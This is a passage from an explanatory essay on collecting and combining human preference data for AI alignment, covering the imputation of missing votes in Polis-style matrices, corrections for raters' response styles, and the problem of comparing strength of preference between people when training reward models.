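where $x_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s vote on statement $j$. The first part adds up the squared errors on votes that people actually cast. The second is a penalty on large numbers, with strength $\lambda$, which keeps the method from reading too much into a few votes.

In the example, one number per person and one per statement are enough. Without the penalty, the three statements can have the numbers 1, 1 and −1, while Ana, Ben and Carla get 1 and David and Eva get −1. Multiplying each person's number by each statement's number reproduces all 14 votes exactly. For Eva's missing vote, the result is (−1) × (−1) = 1, a predicted agreement.

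The penalty pulls the prediction toward 0. If the statements keep their numbers and $\lambda$ is 1, Eva's number $u$ minimizes $2(-1-u)^2 + u^2$, so $u$ is −2/3 and the prediction is 0.67. If she had voted on only one of the first two statements, the prediction would be 0.5, and with no votes it would be 0. Matrix factorization therefore also pulls people with few votes toward the middle, but it can still put them on the correct side of it.

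The method assumes that people who voted alike before will vote alike again, which may not hold for someone with an unusual combination of views. It is still widely useful. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a version of it to score notes.

Researchers who analyze a filled matrix may partly be studying the imputation method. Remesh, a commercial consultation platform, fills in missing votes by probabilistic inference. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used Remesh data, then repeated the analysis on a dataset with no missing votes to check that the inferred votes were not responsible for the results. That dataset came from about 200 people in Britain, in groups of four or five, which were small enough for everyone to vote on everyone else's opinion.

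### Filling gaps with language models

Matrix factorization doesn't use the text of a statement, so it can't do much with one that nobody has voted on. A language model can supply information from the text. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used answers from 68,846 Americans to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They used a language model, Alpaca-7B, to turn the text of each question into a list of numbers. From the survey answers, they also learned numbers to represent each respondent and each year. They trained a smaller network to combine all three and predict whether the respondent would give the positive answer, such as "agree".

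The researchers hid some of the answers and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive answer than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. When individual answers were missing, the model scored 0.868, hardly better than the 0.856 for matrix factorization. When a question was missing for a whole year, the model scored 0.862, compared with 0.807 for matrix factorization and 0.727 for MICE, a standard statistical method that predicts each incomplete variable from the others.

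For questions with no answers in the training data, the score fell to 0.701. The model's estimates of overall support came within five percentage points of the real figure only 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.9 percent when individual answers were missing. So using the question text added little when other people had answered the same question that year, which is usually the case in a Polis matrix. It could add more for a new statement, but those predictions are much less reliable.

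In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested imputation by checking whether an analysis of the filled data would lead to the same conclusion as an analysis of the complete data. They argue that accuracy is the wrong test because always guessing the most likely answer can be accurate, but it makes people look more alike than they are and makes researchers too confident in the results.

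The main comparison used 140 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, the researchers took 500 people and deleted half of the answers, either completely at random, depending on the person's political ideology (which the gap-filling methods could see), or depending on the deleted answer itself. They then filled the gaps and estimated how strongly the answers were related to ideology. The language models received the person's ideology and other background information, along with up to 100 similar people's answers to the same question. The models gave a probability for each option, and the software drew an answer from these probabilities.

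The table gives the typical error in the estimated relationship, followed by coverage, which is how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the correct value. Coverage should be about 95 percent.

| Method | Random gaps | Gaps depend on ideology | Gaps depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with missing answers | 0.040, 95.7% | 0.046, 91.4% | 0.062, 88.6% |
| MICE | 0.038, 95.7% | 0.047, 95.4% | 0.052, 88.4% |
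| Best language model (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.035, 90.6% | 0.044, 88.2% | 0.048, 87.5% |

The language model's errors were slightly smaller than those of MICE, but the differences weren't statistically significant. MICE had better coverage, and its advantage was clear when the gaps depended on ideology. MICE took a few seconds per run on an ordinary machine, while the language model took about 15 minutes on specialized chips. The language model was also less consistent across subjects, with some of its lowest coverage in surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend established methods such as MICE as the default.

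The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and Lee tested predictions about individuals in a very sparse table, since most of the survey's questions appeared in only one year. Holtdirk and colleagues tested a statistical relationship, with answers missing from only one question at a time and full background information on everyone. A Polis matrix is more like Kim and Lee's table, so MICE may not work as well on it as it did for Holtdirk and colleagues.

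No method can fully deal with votes that are missing because of what they would have been. Polis's routing is a milder problem because it depends on recorded votes, which an imputation method could take into account. But participants may also quit because they dislike the statements they are seeing, and the recorded votes can't show how they would have voted on the rest.

### What imputation does to minorities

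Filling in missing votes with a statement's average vote can make a minority's opinion almost disappear. Suppose that 80 people disagree with a statement and 20 agree, but only a tenth of each group votes. If agree counts as 1 and disagree as −1, the eight disagree votes and two agree votes average −0.6, and everyone who didn't vote is assigned that value. The minority's average is then (2 × 1 + 18 × (−0.6))/20 = −0.44 and the majority's is −0.64, so two groups that disagree completely look almost the same.

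Polis uses only the votes people cast, not imputed ones, to calculate the consensus score that Anthropic used to select statements. It estimates agreement within each group as the number of agree votes plus one, divided by the total number of votes plus two. But imputation still affects who belongs to which group, and missing votes can still keep a statement from being selected. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and agreed, the estimate for that group is 2/3. That is below Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723, so the statement would fail even if everyone in the other group supported it.

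A minority's votes also aren't counted separately in the consensus score unless Polis recognizes the minority as a group. Polis never reports more than five groups, and it builds each new grouping on the previous one as votes come in. Gelauff regrouped the participants in 112 conversations using only the final votes. He found the same number of groups as Polis in 70 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He doesn't claim that his groupings are more correct, but they suggest that whether Polis recognizes a minority may depend partly on the order in which votes arrived.

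Better predictions help some groups more than others. Kim and Lee's model was less accurate for racial minorities than for white respondents, for low-income people than for high-income people, and for political independents than for strong partisans. It also underestimated how much people differ within most demographic groups, so a developer who used its predictions would see those groups as more uniform than they are. The developer would also know least about some of the people whose views are already easiest to miss.

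Grossi's more basic objection is that imputation attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. In Konya and colleagues' study, predictions made up about 97 percent of the votes behind each estimate of support. A prediction that the software has rounded to "agree" looks the same as a real vote. Even an ordinary chart can hide whether someone voted. In the picture of a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, that accompanies the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, yellow can mean that someone passed on a statement or never saw it.

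Developers can reduce this problem by marking which votes are predictions. They can also compare the several completed versions of the data that MICE produces, each with different plausible answers in the gaps. If a statement passes the cutoff in some versions and fails in others, the real votes don't show whether it has enough support.

### Choosing which votes to collect

If the aim is only to select a short list of representative statements, most of the matrix may be unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues treat this selection as an election in which statements compete for $k$ places. Choosing the statements with the most support can leave out a large minority. If 51 percent of participants support one set of statements and 49 percent support another, the whole list may come from the first set.

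They want the list to satisfy a condition called justified representation. If the list has $k$ places, then whenever at least $n/k$ of the $n$ participants all agree with some statement, at least one member of that group must agree with something on the list. With 1,000 participants and ten places, this applies to any 100 people who all agree with the same statement. A stronger version requires more for larger groups. If 200 people all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them must agree with two statements on the list. Even this is a weak guarantee, since satisfying one member of the group is enough.

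The method scores a list by how well it serves each participant. The first statement on the list that a participant agrees with adds 1 to the score, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the list's score is the average over participants. Adding a statement for people who agree with nothing on the list therefore raises the score more than adding another for people who already agree with several. Starting from any list, the organizers ask new participants to vote on the listed statements along with some others. They then swap in the statement that would raise the score most, and repeat.

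The organizers can stop when no statement outside the list would raise the average score by $1/k$ or more. This is enough because, if $n/k$ people agreed with some statement but with nothing on the list, adding that statement would give each of them 1 point. The average score would then rise by at least $1/k$, so the organizers wouldn't have stopped yet.

The procedure has to use earlier votes to choose which statements to show next. If organizers choose them all in advance, the number of queries needed for even the weaker guarantee can grow at least as fast as $m^{11}$, where $m$ is the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the queries by about 2,000. The adaptive method needs on the order of $m k^6 \log k \log m$ queries for the stronger guarantee, with one participant per query, so for a fixed $k$ the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than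 the number of statements.

The number of participants needed is still far too large in the worst case. Suppose a consultation selects five of 100 statements, shows each participant 20, and must meet the stronger guarantee with 95 percent certainty. Halpern and colleagues proved a formula that puts the upper limit at about 2.2 billion participants. If the guarantee covers only groups twice as large, the limit falls to about 6.5 million.

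Real consultations may need far fewer votes. Halpern and colleagues tested a version that reuses earlier votes and shows promising statements more often, on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters. With 20 votes per person, the lists met the condition for the stronger guarantee in 83 percent of cases. Choosing the most popular statements met it in 62 percent, even with every vote known. But the simulations needed complete data, so the researchers had filled in the missing votes by matrix factorization. The experiment shows that the method can find a representative list without using most of the votes, but many of the votes used to test the lists were predictions.

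To use the method, organizers must control which statements participants see and set a deadline for new statements, because late ones may not get enough votes. The method also produces a list rather than a full record of what each person thinks, so a developer who needs individual votes would still have to deal with the missing ones.

Organizers can also avoid many of the gaps by offering fewer statements, since people cast about as many votes however many statements there are. But this gives organizers more power over what people can vote on. Gelauff found that in the conversations where participants could vote on nearly every available statement, organizers had approved only about a third of the statements participants submitted.

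## Does the same rating mean the same thing from different people?

Even a table with no missing ratings can mislead, because one rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 4. Several methods correct for this, but they can change which response wins, and some also remove real differences of opinion.

### How people use scales

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. In *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas concentrate on four: agreeing with everything (acquiescence), disagreeing with everything, choosing the ends of the scale (extreme responding) and choosing the middle.

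The simplest way to measure these habits is to count answers. On a five-point scale, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, measure acquiescence as the share of a person's answers that are 4 or 5, extreme responding as the share that are 1 or 5, and middle responding as the share that are 3. Someone who answers 5, 5, 4, 3 and 5 scores 80 percent for acquiescence, 60 percent for extreme responding and 20 percent for middle responding. Counting works fairly well for extreme responding. *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* tested five measures on 6,146 people in 36 countries, and counting endpoint answers did slightly better than the alternatives, such as the standard deviation of a person's answers.

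Acquiescence is harder to measure, because people who agree with a statement may really believe it. In Harzing and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of answers on the five-point scale were positive, but the questions were about things most people want from a job, such as friendly colleagues and security. Researchers can include pairs of opposite statements and see who agrees with both, though good opposites are hard to write. They can also add questions solely to measure response styles. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report moderate to strong agreement between this method and simple counting on who is an extreme responder, but hardly any on who is acquiescent.

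Studies in the review found that all four styles were stable over a year, and that acquiescence was stable over four years. The styles also vary between countries. People in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and used the ends of the scale more than people in England, Germany and France. Other surveys found more extreme answers in Latin America and more middle answers in East Asia. People answering in a second language tend to choose the middle more often, which could matter for PRISM, whose participants all used English.

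Studies disagree about how age and gender affect response styles. In a Belgian sample, demographic variables explained between 1.4 and 8.3 percent of the variation in response styles, so a correction based on age or education would miss most of it.

Response styles can also make unrelated opinions look connected. One study in the review found a correlation of 0.28 between ethnocentrism and caring about health, which fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles. A developer looking for opinion groups could likewise mistake people who tend to agree with any statement for a group with shared views. Acquiescence may also partly explain why most Polis statements draw more agreement than disagreement.

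Harzing and colleagues tried to prevent the problem instead of correcting for it. They surveyed 1,965 undergraduates in 16 countries on a five-point scale and later 1,714 MBA students on a seven-point scale. Middle answers fell from 21.2 to 13.2 percent and extreme answers from 28.2 to 23.2 percent, and countries differed less in their use of both. But extreme answers would have fallen more, from 40 to about 29 percent, if people had chosen at random, because the endpoints are two of five options on one scale and two of seven on the other. The MBA students were also older and answered more questions.

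They had more success with ranking. The MBA students chose their three favorite solutions to each of several management problems, which prevents these habits because nobody can put everything first. The country groups based on these rankings matched established cultural regions better than the groups based on ratings did, although the ranking and rating questions covered different subjects.

### Three raters and two responses

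Most rating data already exists by the time a developer worries about response styles, so the usual remedy is to convert the scores. Suppose two raters give response X a 5 and response Y a 4, while a third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. Two of the three prefer X, but the winner depends on the method:

| Method | X | Y | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 3.67 | 4.33 | Every score as given, habits included | Who gave which score |
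| Subtract each person's average | −0.33 | 0.33 | The gaps between a person's scores | How high or low the person scores overall |
| Standardize | 0.33 | −0.33 | Gaps relative to the person's usual spread | The person's overall level and spread |
| Count each person's preference | 2 | 1 | The order of each person's scores | The size of the gaps |
| Count only gaps of more than 1 point | 0 | 1 | The order, where the gap is large enough | Smaller gaps, and the size of the larger ones |

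Subtracting each person's average lowers both scores from each of the first two raters by 4.5 points and both scores from the third by 3. This can't change the gap between X and Y, because everyone rated both. The subtraction matters when different people rate different responses, because without it a response that happened to get three generous raters would beat an equally good one that got three strict raters.

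Standardizing also divides by the person's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the score, $\mu$ the person's average and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The first two raters have a standard deviation of 0.5, so X gets (5 − 4.5)/0.5 = 1 and Y gets −1. The third has a standard deviation of 2, so X gets −1 and Y gets 1. The third rater's four-point gap now counts the same as the others' one-point gaps, and X wins. (Whether the larger gap should count for more is a separate question.)

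Counting preferences within each person also favors X, by two to one. But a developer who doubts that a one-point gap reflects a real preference may set a tie threshold, and count a preference only when the gap between two scores exceeds it. With a threshold of 1, the first two raters have no preference and Y wins.

The first three methods also assume that going from 4 to 5 on the scale is as big an improvement as going from 1 to 2. Lepinteur and a co-author relaxed this assumption in a replication of more than 80 economics papers that used survey scales. The direction of the effects rarely changed, but their relative sizes became unreliable. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, developers can trust averages more to show which response is better than to show how much better it is.

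### Why standardizing needs many ratings

Standardizing can't capture a person's rating habits from only two ratings. Any two different scores become 1 and −1, so the result is just a vote, and two equal scores can't be standardized because their standard deviation is zero. Four ratings may also be too few, since a rater who gives 50, 50, 50 and 51 gets exactly the same standardized scores as one who gives 50, 50, 50 and 100.

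Adding an unrelated response can even change the winner. If all three raters in the example also give a 1 to a third response, Z, Y's average standardized score is 0.31 higher than X's, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The low score for Z increases the first two raters' standard deviations much more than the third rater's, which may not increase at all, so the first two raters' preference for X shrinks in the standardized scores.

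Standardizing each person's ratings is easier to defend when people rate many responses chosen at random. In *QoNext* (2025), each session had 54 randomized question-and-answer pairs that varied in quality and speed. The researchers standardized each rater's scores, then converted them back to a 1-to-5 scale. Because each person saw a random selection, a low average probably reflected a strict rater rather than a run of bad answers.

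Some researchers use percentiles instead. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which trained a reward model on ratings of written critiques of edited images, describes direct standardization as "not ideal". It replaces each score with its percentile among that annotator's scores, using the midpoint of the range when scores are tied. For example, if an annotator gives a 5 to 80 percent of critiques and a 4 to the rest, a 5 covers the 20th to the 100th percentile and counts as the 60th. From an annotator who gives a 5 only 10 percent of the time, it counts as the 95th. *ReasonEdit* then averages the percentiles across annotators and converts the result into a score for training. This method preserves the order of each person's scores and reflects how rare each score is, but it still assumes that everyone rated critiques of similar quality.

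Another approach is to use only the clearest preferences. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rated replies to questions about culture from 1 to 10. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scored reply with the lowest-scored one for training. Nine replies could form 36 pairs, so using only one pair avoids most of the doubtful comparisons but also discards most of the annotators' ratings.

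No conversion can recover distinctions that raters didn't make. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators judged research questions on a five-point scale, and more than 85 percent of their ratings were 1 or 5. The annotators may have tended to pick extreme scores, or the questions may have been very good or very bad. Either way, the scores can't show which of two questions rated 5 was better.

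### From PRISM's slider to a ranking

PRISM's slider scores clustered at 1 and 100, the ends of the scale, and at 50, where the slider started. A 50 could therefore mean that the participant found the reply mediocre or that they never moved the slider.

Different models sometimes gave a participant identical replies, which let Kirk and colleagues check how consistently people scored. Across 44 such cases, the participant's scores for the same text differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. The researchers therefore recommend a tie threshold between 5 and 10 points. Sana and colleagues counted any difference in scores as a preference, so some of the preferences they recorded may only reflect inconsistent scoring.

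Scores from different people varied much more. Eight participants who typed "hello" got the same standard greeting and scored it anywhere from 21 to 100. They may have wanted different things from a greeting, but it's hard to see a clash of values here, and much of the difference probably comes from how they used the slider.

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues compared the participant's scores for each pair of models in the opening turn of each conversation. If the scores were more than 5 points apart, the model with the higher score won. Otherwise, they gave each model one win and one loss. The main analysis had 35,320 comparisons, or about 168 for each pair of models.

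They then ranked the models using a random walk. At each step, the walker picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that model won against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If X and Y from the earlier example were the only models and there were no tie threshold, the walker would move from X to Y a third of the time and from Y to X two-thirds of the time. It would therefore spend two-thirds of its time at X. With more models, beating a strong one raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, because the walker spends more time at strong models.

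Changing the tie threshold or the ranking method reordered models in the middle of the ranking but hardly affected the top and bottom. Raw and standardized scores put the models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1.0.

Developers still can't ignore response styles when they train a reward model. Each model in the main analysis had ratings from about 790 people, so strict and generous raters would largely have balanced out. But a response in a training set often has a rating from only one person.

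Kirk and colleagues also found only "very minor" differences between the scores of different demographic groups, so groups' scoring habits probably didn't distort PRISM's rankings much. But two groups can have the same average score and still prefer different replies, and a group that tends to score high could think less of the models than its scores suggest.

### When a low average is an opinion

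Kirk and colleagues imagine an optimist whose scores are consistently in the 70s and a pessimist whose scores are 20 or lower. The pessimist may just use the slider differently, or the models may give worse answers to the pessimist's prompts, perhaps because they serve that person's community badly. In the second case, standardizing the scores would hide the difference in quality. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

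The same problem applies to groups. Suppose members of a religious minority rate replies about their faith 30 on average, while other participants rate replies about theirs 70 on average. If a developer subtracts each group's average, the 40-point gap disappears, whatever caused it. Pairwise comparisons don't capture the gap either, because they record only which reply someone preferred, even if that person found all of them insulting.

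Harzing and colleagues warn that standardizing can remove true differences between countries and is suitable only for surveys that cover many subjects. In a survey on one subject, a person's average rating may reflect their opinion. For example, if every statement in a consultation proposed a restriction on AI, someone who sincerely supported them all would look like someone who agrees with everything.

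*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026) reports how 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan rated music clips on 12 descriptions, such as sour, happy and cold. Each person gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Japanese participants chose 1 or 5 only 26 percent of the time, while the others did so almost half the time.

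The largest effect in the raw ratings was the difference in overall level between countries. After Spanio and colleagues standardized each person's ratings, this difference disappeared, and so did the effect of musical experience. As they acknowledge, standardizing guarantees this result because it gives everyone an average of zero. The result therefore can't show that the countries differed only in how people used the scale. Better evidence for a difference in scale use is that Japanese participants gave higher ratings to both positive and negative emotions, which is hard to explain by what they heard.

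Standardizing did preserve differences in how people matched sounds to tastes. Italian and Japanese listeners mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, while Argentine listeners mostly heard them as bitter. Standardizing can preserve disagreement about which item deserves a higher score, but it removes disagreement about whether all of the items deserve high scores.

To separate habit from opinion, researchers need something that everyone rates. In the religious example, the developer could ask both groups to rate the same replies about cooking. If the minority rates these 60 on average and everyone else rates them 70, habit might explain 10 points of the 40-point gap, and opinion of the replies about religion the other 30. This assumes that the minority's habit lowers scores by the same amount on both subjects, and that the two groups like the cooking replies equally.

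Anchoring vignettes work on a similar principle. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for concepts such as political freedom. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and fictional people described in short passages. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, King and colleagues attribute differences in those ratings to how people use the scale. Suppose two people both rate their own political influence as 3, but one rates a fictional person as 2 and the other rates the same person as 4. The first puts themselves above the fictional person and the second below, so their 3s mean different things.

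Vignettes are harder to use for chatbot replies. People can agree on how much influence a fictional voter has, but they may not agree on how good a reply about abortion is. If two groups rate the same sample reply differently, correcting for the difference could remove the disagreement the developer wants to record.

Questions with an objective answer avoid this problem. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, which were related to demographics. A developer could similarly ask raters to judge how long a reply is. But Benjamin and colleagues distinguish habits that apply to all questions from those specific to one kind of question, so a correction based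 on length might not work for judgments of fairness. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* also found that different ways of asking produce different response styles, so the developer would probably need to use the same kind of scale for both sets of questions.

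## Can strength of preference be compared between people?

Suppose a developer has corrected for everyone's rating habits. One participant strongly prefers response X to response Y, and a second slightly prefers Y to X. The developer can check the strength of the first participant's preference against her other answers. But to conclude that X is better for the two of them together, the developer must also assume that her strong preference outweighs the second participant's slight one. Evidence about her alone can't show this.

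### Why choices don't supply a common unit

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that nobody could test the claim that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A popular argument for redistribution used this claim to conclude that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Observers who disagree about which of two goods A prefers can ask A or watch what A does. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins imagined someone insisting that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Others might find this hateful, but they couldn't prove him wrong. Robbins thought the democratic assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction was a convention too.

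*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains that a person's choices can show how strong her preferences are relative to each other, provided that some of the options are gambles. Suppose a participant finds response B as good as a lottery with a 70 percent chance of A, her favorite, and a 30 percent chance of C, her least favorite. On her scale, B lies 70 percent of the way from C to A. Utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for C, B and A fit her choices, but so do 0, 7 and 10, or 100, 107 and 110. No choice she makes can show which set is right. Yet if a developer adds her utilities to other people's, the second set gives her ten times as much influence as the first.

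Harsanyi nevertheless thought that people could compare utilities. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert might try to work out which friend would enjoy it most. He argued that such a guess can be meaningful even if it is wrong, as is more likely with people from a very different background. He conceded that people may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether the admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. Disputes over what a chatbot should say about religion may be more like the art example than the concert example, and a developer knows much less about participants than people know about their friends.

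Refusing to compare strength of preference between people limits how their preferences can be combined. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can turn every possible set of them into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer X to Y if everyone does, its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Amartya Sen's finding that replacing the rankings with utilities doesn't help if each person's utilities have their own scale and zero point. Rules that meet the conditions become possible once some comparison between people is meaningful.

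### What each rule has to compare

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, propose learning a separate reward function for each person or group, then choosing one policy with a social welfare function, a formula that combines several utilities into one number. They use the isoelastic family:

$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

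Here $v_m$ is the utility of person $m$, which must be positive, $M$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula gives the average utility, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it ranks them by the product of everyone's utilities. As $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity, only the worst-off person's utility matters.

In an invented example, Nora prefers response X and Omar prefers Y. The table shows what happens if a developer multiplies Omar's utilities by 10 or adds 10 to them. Omar would make the same choices in every row.

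| | Nora (X, Y) | Omar (X, Y) | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10, 4 | 1, 5 | X, 11 to 9 | Y, 20 to 10 | Y, 4 to 1 |
| Omar's times ten | 10, 4 | 10, 50 | Y, 54 to 20 | Y, 200 to 100 | X, 10 to 4 |
| Omar's plus 10 | 10, 4 | 11, 15 | X, 21 to 19 | X, 110 to 60 | X, 10 to 4 |

The sum needs a common unit, because it weighs Nora's gain of 6 from X against Omar's loss of 4, but it doesn't need a common starting point. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) expresses this by letting $a_i + b u_i$ replace each person's utility $u_i$. The constant $a_i$ can differ between people, but the multiplier $b$ must be the same for everyone.

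The worst-off rule needs common levels, since the developer has to know that Omar is worse off with X than Nora is with Y. Stretching everyone's numbers in the same way doesn't change the result. The product rule works with a separate scale for each person, because multiplying Omar's numbers by ten multiplies both products by ten. But each person's zero must be fixed, since moving Omar's zero can change the winner, as the third row shows. Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 need both a common unit and a common zero.

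A much cruder rule is to count the people who find a response unacceptable, which requires knowing only where each person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

To use the product, the developer might set each person's zero at the value of some fallback, such as a refusal to answer. Pairwise comparisons can't determine this zero, because they show only the differences between rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the values positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Adding 10 to all of Nora's and Omar's original numbers in the table changes the option with the highest product from Y to X, which then has 220 to Y's 210.

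### How strength gets into training data

Standard training with the Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that people may agree almost unanimously even when the difference between two responses hardly matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the frequencies match, both improvements raise the reward equally. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair, which is too few to measure a frequency.

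Choice frequencies don't make strength of preference comparable between people either. If a developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person, the scale of each person's rewards depends on how consistently they choose. Someone who cares a lot but clicks carelessly gets smaller reward differences than someone who cares less but answers consistently, and so has less weight when rewards are summed across people.

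A developer can collect strength more directly by asking whether a preference is slight or clear, or by timing the response, since people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. A signed magnitude combines direction and strength in one number. For example, slider scores of 90 and 50 give +40 for the first response against the second. Whitfill and Slocum use willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They train the reward model to reproduce the amount by minimizing

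$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

averaged over the comparisons, where $w$ is the amount a person would pay to replace response $y$ with $y'$. A $5 improvement then counts as much as five $1 improvements.

They also prove that no training algorithm can always find the most preferred model if it uses only ordinal data, which records which response won but not by how much. Suppose one model gives a better answer to a medical question and another gives a better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each question, so their comparison data are identical, but one cares more about medicine and the other cares more about style. An algorithm that uses only these data must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

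To test the alternative, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five hired labelers, who stated amounts but never paid them. Stating an amount reportedly took 6 to 10 percent longer than making an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on the winners alone. This test favors the first model because it was trained on the task, but it does show that the stated amounts contained information missing from the winners alone.

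In another, more informative experiment, labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favored the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for ordinary DPO. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated. In full-scale training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, but training on stated amounts did better where labelers had stated large amounts and worse on matters of style.

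Whitfill and Slocum state that they are trying to satisfy only the developer's preference, so they don't face the problem of combining different people's preferences. On that basis, they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, since multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the preference it represents. That is true for one person, but when people disagree, the choice of constants determines how much each person counts, as it did for Omar. The theorem gives developers a reason to ask the public how strong their preferences are, but it doesn't show how to combine the answers.

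### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about strength. It uses response times or stated strengths only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest, not as amounts. It usually ranks within one annotator's answers, so a slow reader's times usually aren't compared with a fast reader's.

The reward model learns to give larger reward differences to comparisons higher in the ranking. Suppose it gives one comparison a difference of 2 and another a difference of 1. The training formula treats the ranking as a series of choices, with a fixed 0 at the bottom so that the model also learns to score each comparison's winner above its loser. The probability that the first comparison ranks highest is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.67. The probability that the second then ranks above the 0 is $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or 0.73, so the whole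 ranking has a probability of 0.49. The reverse order has a probability of 0.22. If the annotator's data put the second comparison first, training would increase its difference relative to the other's. With just one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training using 61 to 83 percent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. Real response times didn't help, perhaps because the annotators were also answering other questions. Ranking by stated strength, slight or clear, improved the score on a reward model benchmark by 0.6 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Ranking by how much the four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

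Agreement is a questionable measure of strength. Four annotators might all care intensely about a political question but split three to one, and the method would rank their preference below a trivial one that all four shared. The two signals from individual annotators hardly helped. Ranking preferences within each annotator also treats the strongest preference of someone who barely cares about any of the comparisons the same as the strongest preference of someone who cares deeply.

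### Exaggeration, money and loud minorities

If a developer adds up how strongly participants say they prefer each option, participants have a reason to exaggerate. In the original example, X wins by 11 to 9, but Omar can make Y win by reporting 8 for it instead of 5. Zhong and colleagues assume that people don't exaggerate, and acknowledge later work showing that methods like theirs can reward it. Members of the public who join a consultation to promote a cause have more to gain from exaggerating than hired raters, who may have little.

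Using the median instead of the total reduces the incentive to exaggerate. If five people give a response the grades A, B, B, E and E, its median grade is B, and the person who gave it an A couldn't raise the median with an even higher grade. But the incentive can return when the grades decide which option wins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The median also ignores how far the other grades are from it, which removes much of the information about strength of preference. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* questions whether strategic voting is a defect, arguing that it is beneficial if outcomes are judged by total utility. That judgment depends on comparing utilities between people, which the paper also defends.

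Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A rich participant may offer $50 for one improvement and a poor participant $5 for another, even though the poor participant cares more about theirs. To correct for this, the developer would have to know how much less a dollar means to the rich participant, which is the comparison Robbins said nobody could test.

A small group can prevail even when everyone answers honestly. If ten participants each report a strength of 10 in favor of a response and 90 each report a strength of 1 against it, the ten win by 100 to 90 when the strengths are added. That result may be right if the alternative insults those ten people, and wrong if they are just unusually zealous.

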